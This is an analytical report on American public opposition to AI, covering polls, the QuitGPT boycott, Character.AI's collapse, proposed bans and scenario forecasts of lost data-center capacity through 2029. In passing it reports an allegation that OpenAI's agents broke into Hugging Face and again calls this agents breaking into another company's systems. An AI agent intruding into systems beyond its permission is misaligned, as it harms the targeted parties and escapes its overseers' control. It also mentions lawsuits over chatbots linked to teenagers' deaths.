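*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that recruited people at random. All found more negative than positive views of AI, although the gap depended on the wording. Pew, which offered a middle answer, found 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, and 37% in the middle. Quinnipiac's March poll found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% the reverse. In September, 73% told Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could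 threaten human survival.

The evidence that opposition is still growing is mixed. In Pew Research Center's (2026) yearly figures, the share of respondents who were more concerned than excited jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, and has barely moved since. But in a Bentley University and Gallup survey reported by Semafor, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose later, from 31% to nearly 40% in a year, after two years of improving attitudes.

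Use rose whichever survey one prefers:

| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 52% (2023) | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good (Bentley-Gallup) | 31% (2025) | Nearly 40% |
| Adults who use chatbots (Pew) | 33% (2024) | 49% |
| Monthly users of the ChatGPT app, worldwide (Sensor Tower) | About 620 million (May 2025) | 1 billion (May) |
| Hours spent on AI apps, worldwide (Sensor Tower) | 17.2 billion (first half of 2025) | 36 billion (first half, projected) |

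The chatbot figures come from Mitchell's *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society* (2026), and the hours come from Sensor Tower (2026), a company that estimates app use. The 620 million figure follows from the 62% yearly growth reported in TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

Business use is also growing, but more slowly. A quarter of American businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup found that 16% of employees used AI every day in the third quarter of 2026. AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than either. OpenAI put its annualised revenue above $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion the year before, and Anthropic's rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion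 by April 2026.

### Why people use what they dislike

The explanation can't be only that the critics and the users are different people, because some adults are both. Pew found that 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly and 49% used chatbots, so at least 12% of adults must belong to both groups.

People also judge AI's effect on themselves less harshly than its effect on society. Pew Research Center found that 40% expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years and 16% expected it to help, while 31% expected it to harm them personally and 23% expected it to help them. Because more people expected personal harm than personal benefit, this difference only partly explains the puzzle.

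Most use is also free. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) describes a study of card payments by 174 million consumers, led by Mark Egan of Harvard Business School. Only 2.9% were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. Someone who uses a free chatbot to rewrite a letter has not endorsed the technology. The habit also spreads from work to personal life. PYMNTS's *The AI You're Given vs. the AI You Chose* found that 78% of people whose employer supplied an AI tool also used it for personal tasks.

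Finally, one person who gives up a chatbot loses its help without noticeably slowing AI, so people can consistently keep using it and want the government to act. About eight in ten adults told Labow's pollsters that keeping AI under human control should be a high government priority. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. These answers suggest that opposition is more likely to affect the market through law than through customers refusing to buy.

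### The campaign to leave ChatGPT

The largest consumer boycott of an AI product so far began in early 2026. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had donated $25 million to a political fund that supports President Donald Trump. The campaign gained momentum on 27 February, when OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic had just refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, valued the contract at up to $200 million.

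According to Sensor Tower (2026), Americans removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as the day before. Over the first four days of the reaction, daily removals averaged three times their level in the previous month. AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Uninstall Rate Up 132% Year Over Year as Competition Bites* (2026) cites later Sensor Tower data showing that removals were 413% higher in March and 132% higher in April than a year earlier.

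An app with more users will have more removals even without a backlash. ChatGPT's user base grew by 62% in the year to May. Assuming the same annual growth for March and April, removals per user were about 3.2 times the previous year's level in March (5.13 ÷ 1.62) and 1.4 times in April (2.32 ÷ 1.62). By this rough measure, most of the surge lasted between one and two months. Removing the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and people can still use ChatGPT in a browser.

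Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gained customers for longer. The number of American consumers paying for it kept rising after a spike in March and grew by roughly 75% from January to mid-May, according to card data in The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026).

But the boycott can't explain all of that growth, because much of it came before the boycott. Apptopia (2026), another app-tracking company, put Claude's share of daily American users at about 1.5% in January and nearly 4% in February. OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal with one day of February left. BusinessGhana's *Claude subscriptions are rising*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article, reports that sign-ups rose most sharply between late January, when the press reported Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and 26 February. Anthropic had also released new tools for programmers and office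 workers and run Super Bowl commercials mocking ChatGPT's plan to show advertisements. People may have admired Anthropic's refusal before they had any reason to punish OpenAI, but these figures can't separate the effect of that admiration from the appeal of the tools.

ChatGPT was also already losing ground to Google's Gemini. Visits to ChatGPT's website fell 5.6% in December 2025, while visits to Gemini's rose 28%, according to Fortune (2026). By the end of May, ChatGPT had 46.4% of the market for AI assistants, Gemini 27.7% and Claude about 10.3%, according to Sensor Tower figures in Fortune (2026). Gemini's gains are weak evidence of the boycott's effect, since Google also signed a Pentagon deal in 2026.

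### A change of supplier

The total market kept growing. Sensor Tower expected spending inside AI apps to pass $4 billion in the first half of 2026, 36% more than in the previous half-year. ChatGPT was still adding paying subscribers rapidly in March, according to the card data. Claude's app reached 56 million monthly users in the second quarter, up 640% in a year, according to ICT Business' *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Monthly Users in Record Time* (2026). That is a gain of about 48 million, compared with about 380 million for ChatGPT.

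Many of the people who tried Claude didn't leave ChatGPT. ICT Business reports that Americans who had ChatGPT and installed Claude in early 2026 were using ChatGPT only 5% less a month later. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a small survey, similarly found that its 237 respondents typically used two or three assistants.

The Harvard study helps explain how a company can lose customers while the market gains them. The four largest providers kept only 20% to 45% of their subscribers for a year, but consumers increasingly saw the services as close substitutes and were more loyal to AI than to any one provider. PNC Bank, by contrast, found that subscriptions were "getting stickier", according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*. These findings are compatible if PNC counted a household that moved from ChatGPT to Claude as still subscribing. PNC also found that the share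 of households paying for AI had risen by about 155% in a year, though only to about 2%.

By June, the QuitGPT campaign claimed 700,000 pledges to cancel, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). That is 0.07% of ChatGPT's monthly app users. If all 700,000 had been paying $20 a month and had cancelled for a year, OpenAI would have lost $168 million, less than 1% of its annualised revenue at the end of 2025.

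OpenAI's gross loss, then, was probably small. For the whole market, leakage was probably close to 1, because most people who left had another chatbot to use and many had already installed it. Some may have given up chatbots entirely, but too few to show up in the totals. *Is ChatGPT headed the way of MSN?* (Makwana, 2026) discusses a drop in OpenAI's paid subscriptions by July. Since that was more than four months after the Pentagon deal, competition is a likelier cause than the backlash.

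The boycott targeted one company's conduct, so it is a poor test of what would happen if people turned against all chatbots. ChatGPT users could switch to Claude, much as Bud Light drinkers switched beers, but someone who objected to AI in general would have to do without it.

### Character.AI

Character.AI is one AI business that shrank. Its users chat with invented characters or imitations of real and fictional people, often for companionship. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded it in 2021, and investors valued it at $1 billion in March 2023. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December, a buyer won its platform with a bid of just over $32 million, pending court approval.

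The winning bid is about 3% of the 2023 valuation, but not all of the drop can be attributed to public anger, because much of the value had moved to Google. In August 2024, Google hired both founders and some of their researchers and paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and buy out its investors. Character.AI then largely stopped building its own large models. The 2023 investors had been paying for a team that might compete with OpenAI, and that team left two months before the first lawsuit over a child's death.

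The legal pressure began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot. Other families also sued, and state officials took action. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of the families' lawsuits.

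That restriction probably cost the company little revenue directly. The company said under-18s were less than 10% of its users, and its chief executive expected annualised revenue of about $50 million by the end of 2025. If teenagers had brought in as much per person as adults, losing all of them would have cost at most about $5 million a year. The true share of under-18s may have been higher, because children can lie about their age. Some adults may also have left to avoid age checks.

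Legal fees, settlements and lost investment could easily have cost more. A company that spends more than it earns has to keep raising money, and few investors want to pay for unresolved lawsuits over children's deaths. Public opinion can affect a market this way, by making capital harder to raise, though it is an inference that it did so here. Character.AI had other problems that would have worried investors anyway. It had about 20 million monthly users in 2025, most of whom paid nothing, and every conversation used computing power. Larger companies, including Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, were offering similar characters.

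OpenAI faced a similar lawsuit in August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, sued it over his death. ChatGPT still reached a billion monthly users nine months later, but OpenAI had far more money than Character.AI and a product with many other uses. The lawsuits against Character.AI most likely hastened the end of a company that had already lost its founders and had no cheap way to serve its users. How long it would have survived without the lawsuits is unknown.

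Companion chatbots elsewhere grew while the first lawsuits were in court. The analytics company Appfigures counted 60 million downloads of companion apps in the first half of 2025, 88% more than a year earlier. Those figures predate the limits on under-18s, so they can't show what teenagers did afterwards. But teenagers had alternatives. In a Pew survey from autumn 2025, 9% of American teenagers used Character.AI and 59% used ChatGPT.

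Restrictions also spread beyond one company. California began requiring safeguards for minors on companion chatbots in January 2026, and Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters that month. Adults have lost much less access. Character.AI says its service will keep running under the new owner, who will not receive the accounts or data of under-18s. The lasting contraction is probably in companion products for minors, though some of that use may have moved to general-purpose chatbots.

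### Laws on advanced AI

The most restrictive proposal in the United States is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. The bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The precursor clause matters most for the existing market. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover systems already in use.

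In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), as a priority for the next Congress. This could slow the development of new chatbots while leaving existing ones on sale. Deciding what the ban covers would be difficult because developers already use AI to write much of their code. A ban on models that train other models without human direction would stop far less work than a ban on any use of AI in AI research.

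The table shows how far these and other measures had progressed by early December 2026. The Next Web reported the details of Anthropic's bill and the EU's new powers.

| Measure | What it would restrict or require | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, "precursor" systems and advanced development | Introduced, not passed |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement | AI that builds better AI | A stated priority for the next Congress |
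| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Lets the government block a model if it shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Circulating in Congress; Anthropic is rewriting the part that overrides state laws |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties | Signed; due to apply from January 2027 |
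| EU AI Act | Lets the European Commission restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider | Powers in force since August 2026 |

The two state laws add paperwork and some legal risk, but they don't stop anyone from training or selling a model. States have done more to slow frontier AI by pausing data centers. Lawsuits may matter more than the safety laws. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that weak safeguards let its agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

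A federal ban is unlikely in the near term. If Sanders and Casar's bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and they would have to reintroduce it. If the president vetoed it, Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Trump has been inconsistent on AI's risks. He called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" in September, set up an AI task force in October and said in early November that he didn't mind guardrails. But he has consistently opposed slowing American developers down, and on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

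His main argument is that China would gain an advantage. Voters seem less persuaded by it than he is. Slightly under half of adults thought competing with China should be a high priority (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Ortutay and Sanders also report that leaders of the companies building frontier models have called for a slowdown to let regulation catch up. If Congress did require one, the companies' support would make it harder to tell how much of the effect came from the public.

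Neither party has much to gain yet from taking the lead on AI. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, but 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle it better. When people broadly agree on an issue but neither party leads on it, legislation can stall for years or pass quickly after an accident.

The strictest federal action on AI in 2026, like the restrictions on DJI's drones, did not come from a public campaign. In June the government ordered Anthropic to shut down its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a disputed method of bypassing their safeguards. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. The Next Web thought the dispute had so far helped Anthropic with consumers, and by November the company had released successors to both models.

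### Where the work could move

If the United States banned some kinds of AI, leakage would depend on whether the ban covered using models or training new ones.

Use would be hard to stop because anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has released its internal numbers) and run it on their own or rented computers. The best of these models are Chinese and some months behind the leading American ones. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Amazon's open-weight model Ergo completed 65% of tasks on the company's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85%. A programmer who lost Opus and switched to Ergo would still complete about three-quarters as many tasks (65 ÷ 85), at a tenth of the cost. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests.

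A law could forbid American businesses to use such models, and large ones would probably comply. Individuals might not, as some Italians used VPNs to get around the block on ChatGPT. But a downloaded model doesn't improve by itself. If training stopped everywhere, leakage in use would be high at first, and the whole market would then fall further behind its baseline each year.

Training is harder to move to China because it needs huge numbers of advanced chips. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for such chips in overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had used those data centers to get around earlier import limits. If Moonshot loses that access entirely, it expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more, according to unnamed sources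 in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

These controls would keep leakage to China low only if they survived the ban. If American developers could no longer use the chips they had planned to buy, the manufacturers would have stock to sell and a strong reason to lobby for looser export rules. Smuggling would also become more tempting. Chinese developers would keep making their own progress, which wouldn't count as leakage even if it put them ahead.

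Other countries are a more likely destination. American companies already rent or own data centers in Europe, Asia and the Gulf, and could train models there if a ban covered only work done in the United States. A ban that applied to American companies wherever they operate would prevent this, though researchers could still leave to join a foreign developer. A few hundred specialists could move within months, but it could take years to rebuild the computing capacity they need.

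Governments elsewhere would also face less domestic pressure to copy an American ban. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults felt positive about AI than negative. Fear tended to be greater in wealthy countries with many daily users, according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026). Those are also the countries with the money and engineers to host frontier developers, so the countries most willing to host them may not be the best equipped to do so.

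A restriction in one country can also reduce activity in others. When Anthropic obeyed the June order, it shut the two models down worldwide, so even customers in countries whose governments had never objected lost access. Some could use a rival's model instead, but no other company could offer Fable 5. A ban on the leading American developers would also affect customers worldwide at first, because the rest of the world buys its most capable models from them.

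## Making a forecast for frontier AI

A federal ban would reduce AI capacity far more than a county's refusal of one data center, but it is much less likely. A forecast has to weigh both the size of an effect and its probability. Forecasters usually start with a reference class, a set of past cases that gives them an initial estimate, but people disagree about which cases AI belongs with.

### Choosing the reference class

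Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, places AI among general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the printing press, which spread through the whole economy and lead to further inventions. He writes in *The Coming Wave* that "proliferation is the default" for these technologies. Societies that resisted them eventually adopted them. The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, and Japan's rulers shut out the world for almost 300 years before the country adopted foreign technology.

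Charlie Harrison (2023) replies in *Efficacy of AI Activism* that the same examples show how long resistance can last. Delaying a technology for centuries would be a failure to someone who wants to stop it forever, but in a three-year forecast it would mean an almost total loss of the market.

Harrison also thinks general-purpose technologies are the wrong comparison, because the people and motives behind a technology affect how easily others can restrain it. Individual inventors developed the telephone and the car. A handful of very large companies build frontier AI, while the United States and China compete over it. Harrison therefore looks for cases with similar developers and similar reasons for restraint, and estimates how many percentage points protest added to the chance of each outcome. Some of the estimates are:

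| Outcome | Points added by protest |
|---|---|
| Harvard cancels SCoPEx, an experiment on dimming sunlight to cool the Earth | 30–60 |
| Europe halts approvals of modified crops | 30–50 |
| Germany phases out nuclear power | 10–30 |
| Countries ban CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, in the late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Governments agree stricter international limits on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

These figures are rough. Harrison discloses having spent two to five hours on each case and having taken part in AI protests. The speed of the work shows in places, such as a remark that Italy never introduced nuclear power, although the country once had four reactors.

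The estimates also come from campaigns that succeeded. Suppose protest added 40 points in one case and nothing in three similar campaigns that failed. A forecaster who doesn't yet know how the AI campaign will turn out needs the average effect, which would be 10 points. The largest effect in the table also comes from the case least like frontier AI. SCoPEx was a university project that had not yet flown, and Harrison notes that universities are probably more sensitive to public pressure than companies that have already invested large sums.

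*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research group AI Impacts, draws on Jeffrey Heninger's research on three cases: nuclear power, cooling the Earth artificially, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. In all three, social norms held back technologies that could have been worth billions or trillions of dollars. Official rules enforced the norms on nuclear power and challenge trials. Research on cooling the Earth was not formally banned, but climate scientists and campaigners largely prevented it. Regulators had little reason to relax the rules, because people blame officials for approving something harmful but rarely credit them for approving something useful.

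Blocking the use of a technology can also slow its development. Builders normally cut costs as they gain experience, so a country that builds few nuclear reactors keeps paying high prices for them. AI Impacts is unsure how far this applies to AI, since a developer might improve a dangerous model without selling it widely. It also expects companies to capture more of the value of AI than they could of nuclear power, whose health benefits were spread across the population. Companies that expect large profits have more reason to fight restrictions.

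Heninger has argued separately that regulation could stall AI for decades without any wider disaster. No American nuclear reactor that started construction after 1978 opened before 2023, yet the rest of the economy kept growing. Someone told in 1978 about the coming stall might have predicted a war or an economic collapse. Heninger also thinks that expertise tends to concentrate in a few places and is hard to rebuild elsewhere, so strict rules in a leading country can slow an industry worldwide. If so, leakage from an American restriction would be low.

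AI models repay investment much faster than nuclear reactors, which is a good reason to expect restrictions on AI to be rarer and shorter than those on nuclear power. A developer can train and release a model within a year and may recover the cost a few years later, so politicians who restricted AI would be giving up benefits that voters could expect soon. But the data centers behind the models are long-term investments that still need lenders.

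General-purpose technologies are the better guide to whether AI will still be spreading in 2050. The restricted technologies are more useful for a 2029 forecast, as long as the forecaster doesn't treat them as typical, because they show how much a market can lose in a few years.

### Comparing the cases by their features

Six features may help predict whether a loss will last. Four make a lasting loss more likely. Fixed sites give opponents something to block. Customers with close substitutes lose little, so they have less reason to defend the product. If a single body can veto the activity everywhere, opponents need to persuade only that body, and a shocking accident can persuade it quickly. The other two features make a lasting loss less likely. The activity can move if rival locations are open to it, and visible benefits give users a reason to defend it.

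| Feature | Nuclear power | Modified crops in Europe | Hobby drones | Police facial recognition | Consumer facial recognition | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sites | Yes | Fields only | No | No | No | Data centers only |
| Close substitutes | Yes | Yes | Few | Some | Yes | Few |
| Single point of veto | Often | Yes | Yes | No | The company itself | Possibly for models |
| Rival places to go | Few | For research | Unclear | Many | Some | Some |
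| Shocking accident | Yes | No | No | Wrongful arrests | No | Not on that scale |
| Benefits users can see | Few | Few | Yes | Mostly police | Some | Yes |
| Lasting loss | Large in some countries | Large for planting | None shown | Probably small | Mostly temporary | To be forecast |

The two technologies with large, lasting losses both had fixed sites, close substitutes, a strong veto against them and benefits that customers could hardly see. Of these traits, frontier AI has only the fixed sites, in the case of data centers, and perhaps the veto. Europe's halt on modified crops also shows that opponents can shrink a market without an accident caused by the technology itself.

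Some of the scores for frontier AI rest on very little evidence. The only evidence for a single point of veto is a federal order that made Anthropic shut down two models in June 2026. Data centers have no such single point, because hundreds of councils each make their own decisions. The score for substitutes is also uncertain, because no country has removed all of its chatbots. Italy blocked only one, for four weeks, when few people depended on it.

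The evidence on rival places is better but mixed. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 gigawatts of data centers would take about 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. China has enough electricity but fewer advanced chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center. Korolov also reports that many places outside the United States already have moratoriums. So some blocked American capacity could move abroad, but probably not most of it, and not quickly.

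With only five past cases and six features, many rules would fit the table equally well. A forecaster can use the table as a reason to raise or lower an estimate, but can't calculate a probability from it.

### A baseline for 2029

The forecast concerns the electrical power that AI chips and their supporting equipment, such as cooling, can draw at the end of 2029. The starting point is uncertain. Aigazine's *AI Data Center Power Hits 30 GW* reports an Epoch AI estimate of about 30 gigawatts worldwide. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the electricity research institute EPRI and Epoch AI, put the American figure at only about 5 gigawatts in August 2025 and forecast more than 50 by 2030, according to T&D World's *EPRI, Epoch AI Joint Report Forecasts Surging Power Demand*. Rapid growth explains part of the gap between the two estimates, which may also define AI capacity differently.

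SemiAnalysis, the research company that tracks construction sites, expected far more. In October it forecast that about 100 gigawatts of data centers would open in the United States in 2027 and 2028 alone. Adding existing data centers and another year at the 2028 pace would bring the total close to 200 gigawatts by the end of 2029, though not all of it would be for AI.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, expects much slower growth. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it projects that the world's data centers will use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, an increase equal to an average draw of about 53 gigawatts. If the 100 gigawatts in SemiAnalysis's forecast ran at 60% of capacity on average, they would draw 60 gigawatts, so two years of American construction would add more demand than the IEA projects for the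 whole world over five years.

An illustrative baseline for the United States is 100 gigawatts, twice the lower figure of 50 and half the higher figure of 200. The world baseline depends on the American share. Breakthrough Energy's *The U.S. and China drive data center power consumption* gives an earlier IEA projection of 425 terawatt-hours for the United States in 2030, or about 45% of the world total. SemiAnalysis's figures for 2027 imply a share of about three-quarters. A share of just over 60%, between these two, gives a world baseline of 160 gigawatts.

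Any such baseline can go out of date quickly. In December 2025 the research company BloombergNEF forecast 36% more data center demand in 2035 than it had seven months earlier, according to MishTalk's *How Much Additional Power Will Data Centers Need by 2035?*. In November 2026 SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of spending on AI chips in 2028 by 28%, 11 days after publishing the previous version, according to *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026).

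That cut does not appear to be mainly a result of the backlash, although it came just after the November elections. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) reports that slower revenue growth at AI developers and tighter financing mattered more than delayed data centers. 456X Semi-AI attributes much of the lower spending to falling chip prices. SemiAnalysis also cut its forecast of power demand, and 60% of the reduction for 2030 came from expecting chips to need less electricity. A market's power use can therefore fall short of a forecast by more than its computing does.

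### Three scenarios

Each scenario needs a probability, a gross loss, a leakage figure and a duration. All the inputs below are illustrative. Some draw on the past cases, and the rest are judgments that readers can replace.

**Local friction.** Councils and states keep delaying or refusing data centers, but no national limit follows. This scenario gets a probability of 85% because it is already happening. The middle estimate of the capacity that opponents stop in a year was 4.8 gigawatts, or about 8% of the American additions that SemiAnalysis expected for 2028. Applying 8% to the whole 2029 baseline gives a gross loss of 8 gigawatts. This may be too high, because opponents rarely close running data centers. Some of the projects would also have been late anyway. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) describes shortages of skilled workers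 and equipment that threaten even projects backed by large technology companies.

On the other hand, the estimates have risen since the elections. SemiAnalysis's October audit found that local moratoriums were likely to delay 2.3 gigawatts, not counting the permit freeze in Texas. By mid-November, its forecast included delays of 5.8 gigawatts across the country, according to EconoTimes. The newsletter article *SOX plunges 12.2% as midterm backlash hits AI chip demand timing* (Sean, 2026) reports that the bank UBS considered about 30% of American additions in 2028 at risk of a pause. Much of the capacity at risk will probably still open, but a gross loss of 20% is possible given the UBS figure.

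In this scenario, half of the lost capacity moves elsewhere in the United States and another tenth goes abroad. The friction lasts two years. Many local pauses are shorter, but councils can renew them. Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*, a blog post by a cooling-equipment seller, reports at least 42 new local bans between 2 June and 29 July 2026. One pause it describes, in Sarasota County, Florida, runs until at least July 2027.

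**National restriction after an accident.** In this scenario, the federal government halts or tightly limits new AI data centers or the training of advanced models. Its probability combines two estimates. The first is the chance that, by the end of 2029, an accident kills many people or does billions of dollars of damage, and the public clearly blames AI. Nuclear power had three major accidents in about 70 years, or roughly a one-in-eight chance over any three years. AI is changing much faster, and OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's systems, so 30% seems more reasonable.

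The second estimate is the chance that Washington responds with a national limit. Japan kept its reactors shut after Fukushima, and Ukraine stopped building new ones four years after Chernobyl, but the United States passed no national ban after Three Mile Island. Two of the three countries imposed limits, but three cases are a tiny sample. The estimate for AI is lower, at 40%, because AI has more users to defend it than nuclear power had and the president opposes strict rules, although his term ends in January 2029. Multiplying the first estimate, 30%, by 40% gives 12%. A national limit without an accident would have similar effects but is much less likely, so the 12% covers it too.

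If a market grows by 40% a year, a one-year halt leaves it about 29% below its baseline, or a gross loss of about 30 gigawatts. None of the lost capacity can move within the United States, and 30% of it goes abroad. The restriction lasts four years, only part of which falls before the end of 2029. Developers could catch up quickly after an early repeal, because the largest sites can go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI.

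**Coordinated international limits.** In this scenario, the United States, China and most other countries with large data centers agree to limit AI capacity. The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol on CFCs. Scientists warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy ozone, researchers discovered the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and governments signed the protocol in 1987. By Harrison's account, the United States could expect about $3.5 trillion in benefits from applying the protocol alone, at a cost of about $21 billion. The chemical company DuPont also expected to profit from selling substitutes.

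AI has neither advantage. Governments believe they gain by having more of it than their rivals, and its largest producers have no substitute to sell. The probability of such a treaty is therefore only 3%. If capacity would otherwise grow 40% a year, an 18-month halt would leave it about 40% below baseline everywhere, a shortfall of 40 gigawatts in the United States and 64 worldwide. A tenth of that capacity would move to countries that refuse to sign. Treaties are slow to negotiate and undo, so the limits would last ten years.

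| | Local friction | National restriction | International limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| Gross loss where the limits apply | 8 GW | 30 GW | 64 GW |
| Leakage within the United States | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Leakage abroad | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Net loss, United States | 4 GW | 30 GW | 40 GW |
| Net loss, world | 3.2 GW | 21 GW | 57.6 GW |
| Duration | 2 years | 4 years | 10 years |

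The expected shortfall is each net loss multiplied by its probability, added together. For the United States:

0.85 × 4 + 0.12 × 30 + 0.03 × 40 = 8.2 GW

That is 8.2% of the American baseline. The same calculation for the world gives a shortfall of 7 gigawatts, or 4.4% of the world baseline. The world shortfall is smaller in gigawatts as well as in percentage terms because some of the capacity that the United States loses opens in other countries.

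The local friction scenario, with a 4% shortfall in the United States, is by far the most likely. The average shortfall is higher, at 8.2%, because it includes two unlikely scenarios with large losses. At 40% annual growth, a 4% shortfall puts the country about six weeks behind its baseline, and an 8.2% shortfall puts it about three months behind.

### The inputs that matter most

The next table changes one input at a time. When the probability of one restriction rises, the probability of local friction falls by the same amount.

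| Input | Range tried | Expected US shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| US baseline | 50–200 GW | 4.1–16.4 GW |
| Gross loss from local friction | 3–20% | 6.1–13.3 GW |
| Probability of a national restriction | 4–25% | 6.1–11.6 GW |
| Gross loss under a national restriction | 15–60% | 6.4–11.8 GW |
| Leakage within the US under local friction | 0.8–0.2 | 6.2–10.2 GW |
| Probability of international limits | 1–8% | 7.5–10 GW |

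Changing the baseline affects the result in gigawatts more than changing any other input, but the percentage stays at 8.2%. Among the inputs that describe the backlash, the gross loss from local friction matters most because that scenario is so likely. A better count of the blocked projects that had land, power and financing would improve the forecast more than another opinion poll would.

Capacity moving abroad doesn't change the American result, but it reduces the world shortfall. The expected world shortfall would be 7.7 gigawatts if 10% of the capacity lost under a national restriction moved abroad, and 5.5 gigawatts if 70% did.

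Adding up the losses over time changes the ranking. One gigawatt missing for one year is a gigawatt-year. If each American net loss stayed the same size for the whole duration of its scenario, the expected total would be:

0.85 × 4 × 2 + 0.12 × 30 × 4 + 0.03 × 40 × 10 = 33.2 gigawatt-years

Local friction accounts for 41% of the expected shortfall at the end of 2029 but only 20% of this total. How long a national restriction lasts becomes the most important input. If it lasted one year, the total would fall to 22.4 gigawatt-years. If it lasted 22 years, the estimated median for national restrictions on nuclear power, the total would rise to 98. Assuming a constant loss is crude, since developers may catch up after a short halt and fall further behind during a long one. Still, a forecast for the 2030s depends more on how restrictions end than on how many data centers councils refuse in 2027.

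### Questions with clear answers

A useful forecasting question specifies an event, a deadline and a source that will settle the answer. "Will the backlash slow AI?" can't be scored, because people could still disagree about the answer in 2030. The probabilities below are judgments, and those for national and international limits come directly from the scenarios.

| Question | What would settle it | Probability |
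|---|---|---|
| Will Texas's environmental regulator issue a new permit to a data center by 30 June 2027? | The regulator's permit records | 70% |
| Will at least five states have a statewide halt on permits for large data centers on 31 December 2027? | State laws and executive orders | 25% |
| By the end of 2028, will developers have revived or replaced at least half the capacity of the 16 projects that stopped in the third quarter of 2026? | Permits, satellite images and company statements | 50% |
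| Before the end of 2029, will a federal limit on AI training or data centers, covering more than one company, be in force for at least 90 days? | Federal laws and orders | 15% |
| Will the United States and China both join a binding agreement that limits AI capacity by the end of 2029? | The text of the agreement | 3% |
| Will the United States have at least 95 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2029? | Epoch AI's estimate | 50% |

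The federal question gets 15% because an international agreement would also need an American limit. The 90-day minimum excludes brief emergency orders, and the requirement to cover more than one company excludes orders like the one against Anthropic.

The last question is a better test of the baseline than of the backlash's effect, because American capacity could fall short of 95 gigawatts if investors lose interest, or exceed it despite a large loss to local opposition. The question about the 16 stopped projects is the most useful for improving the forecast, since nobody has measured leakage and developers will leave evidence of where they went.

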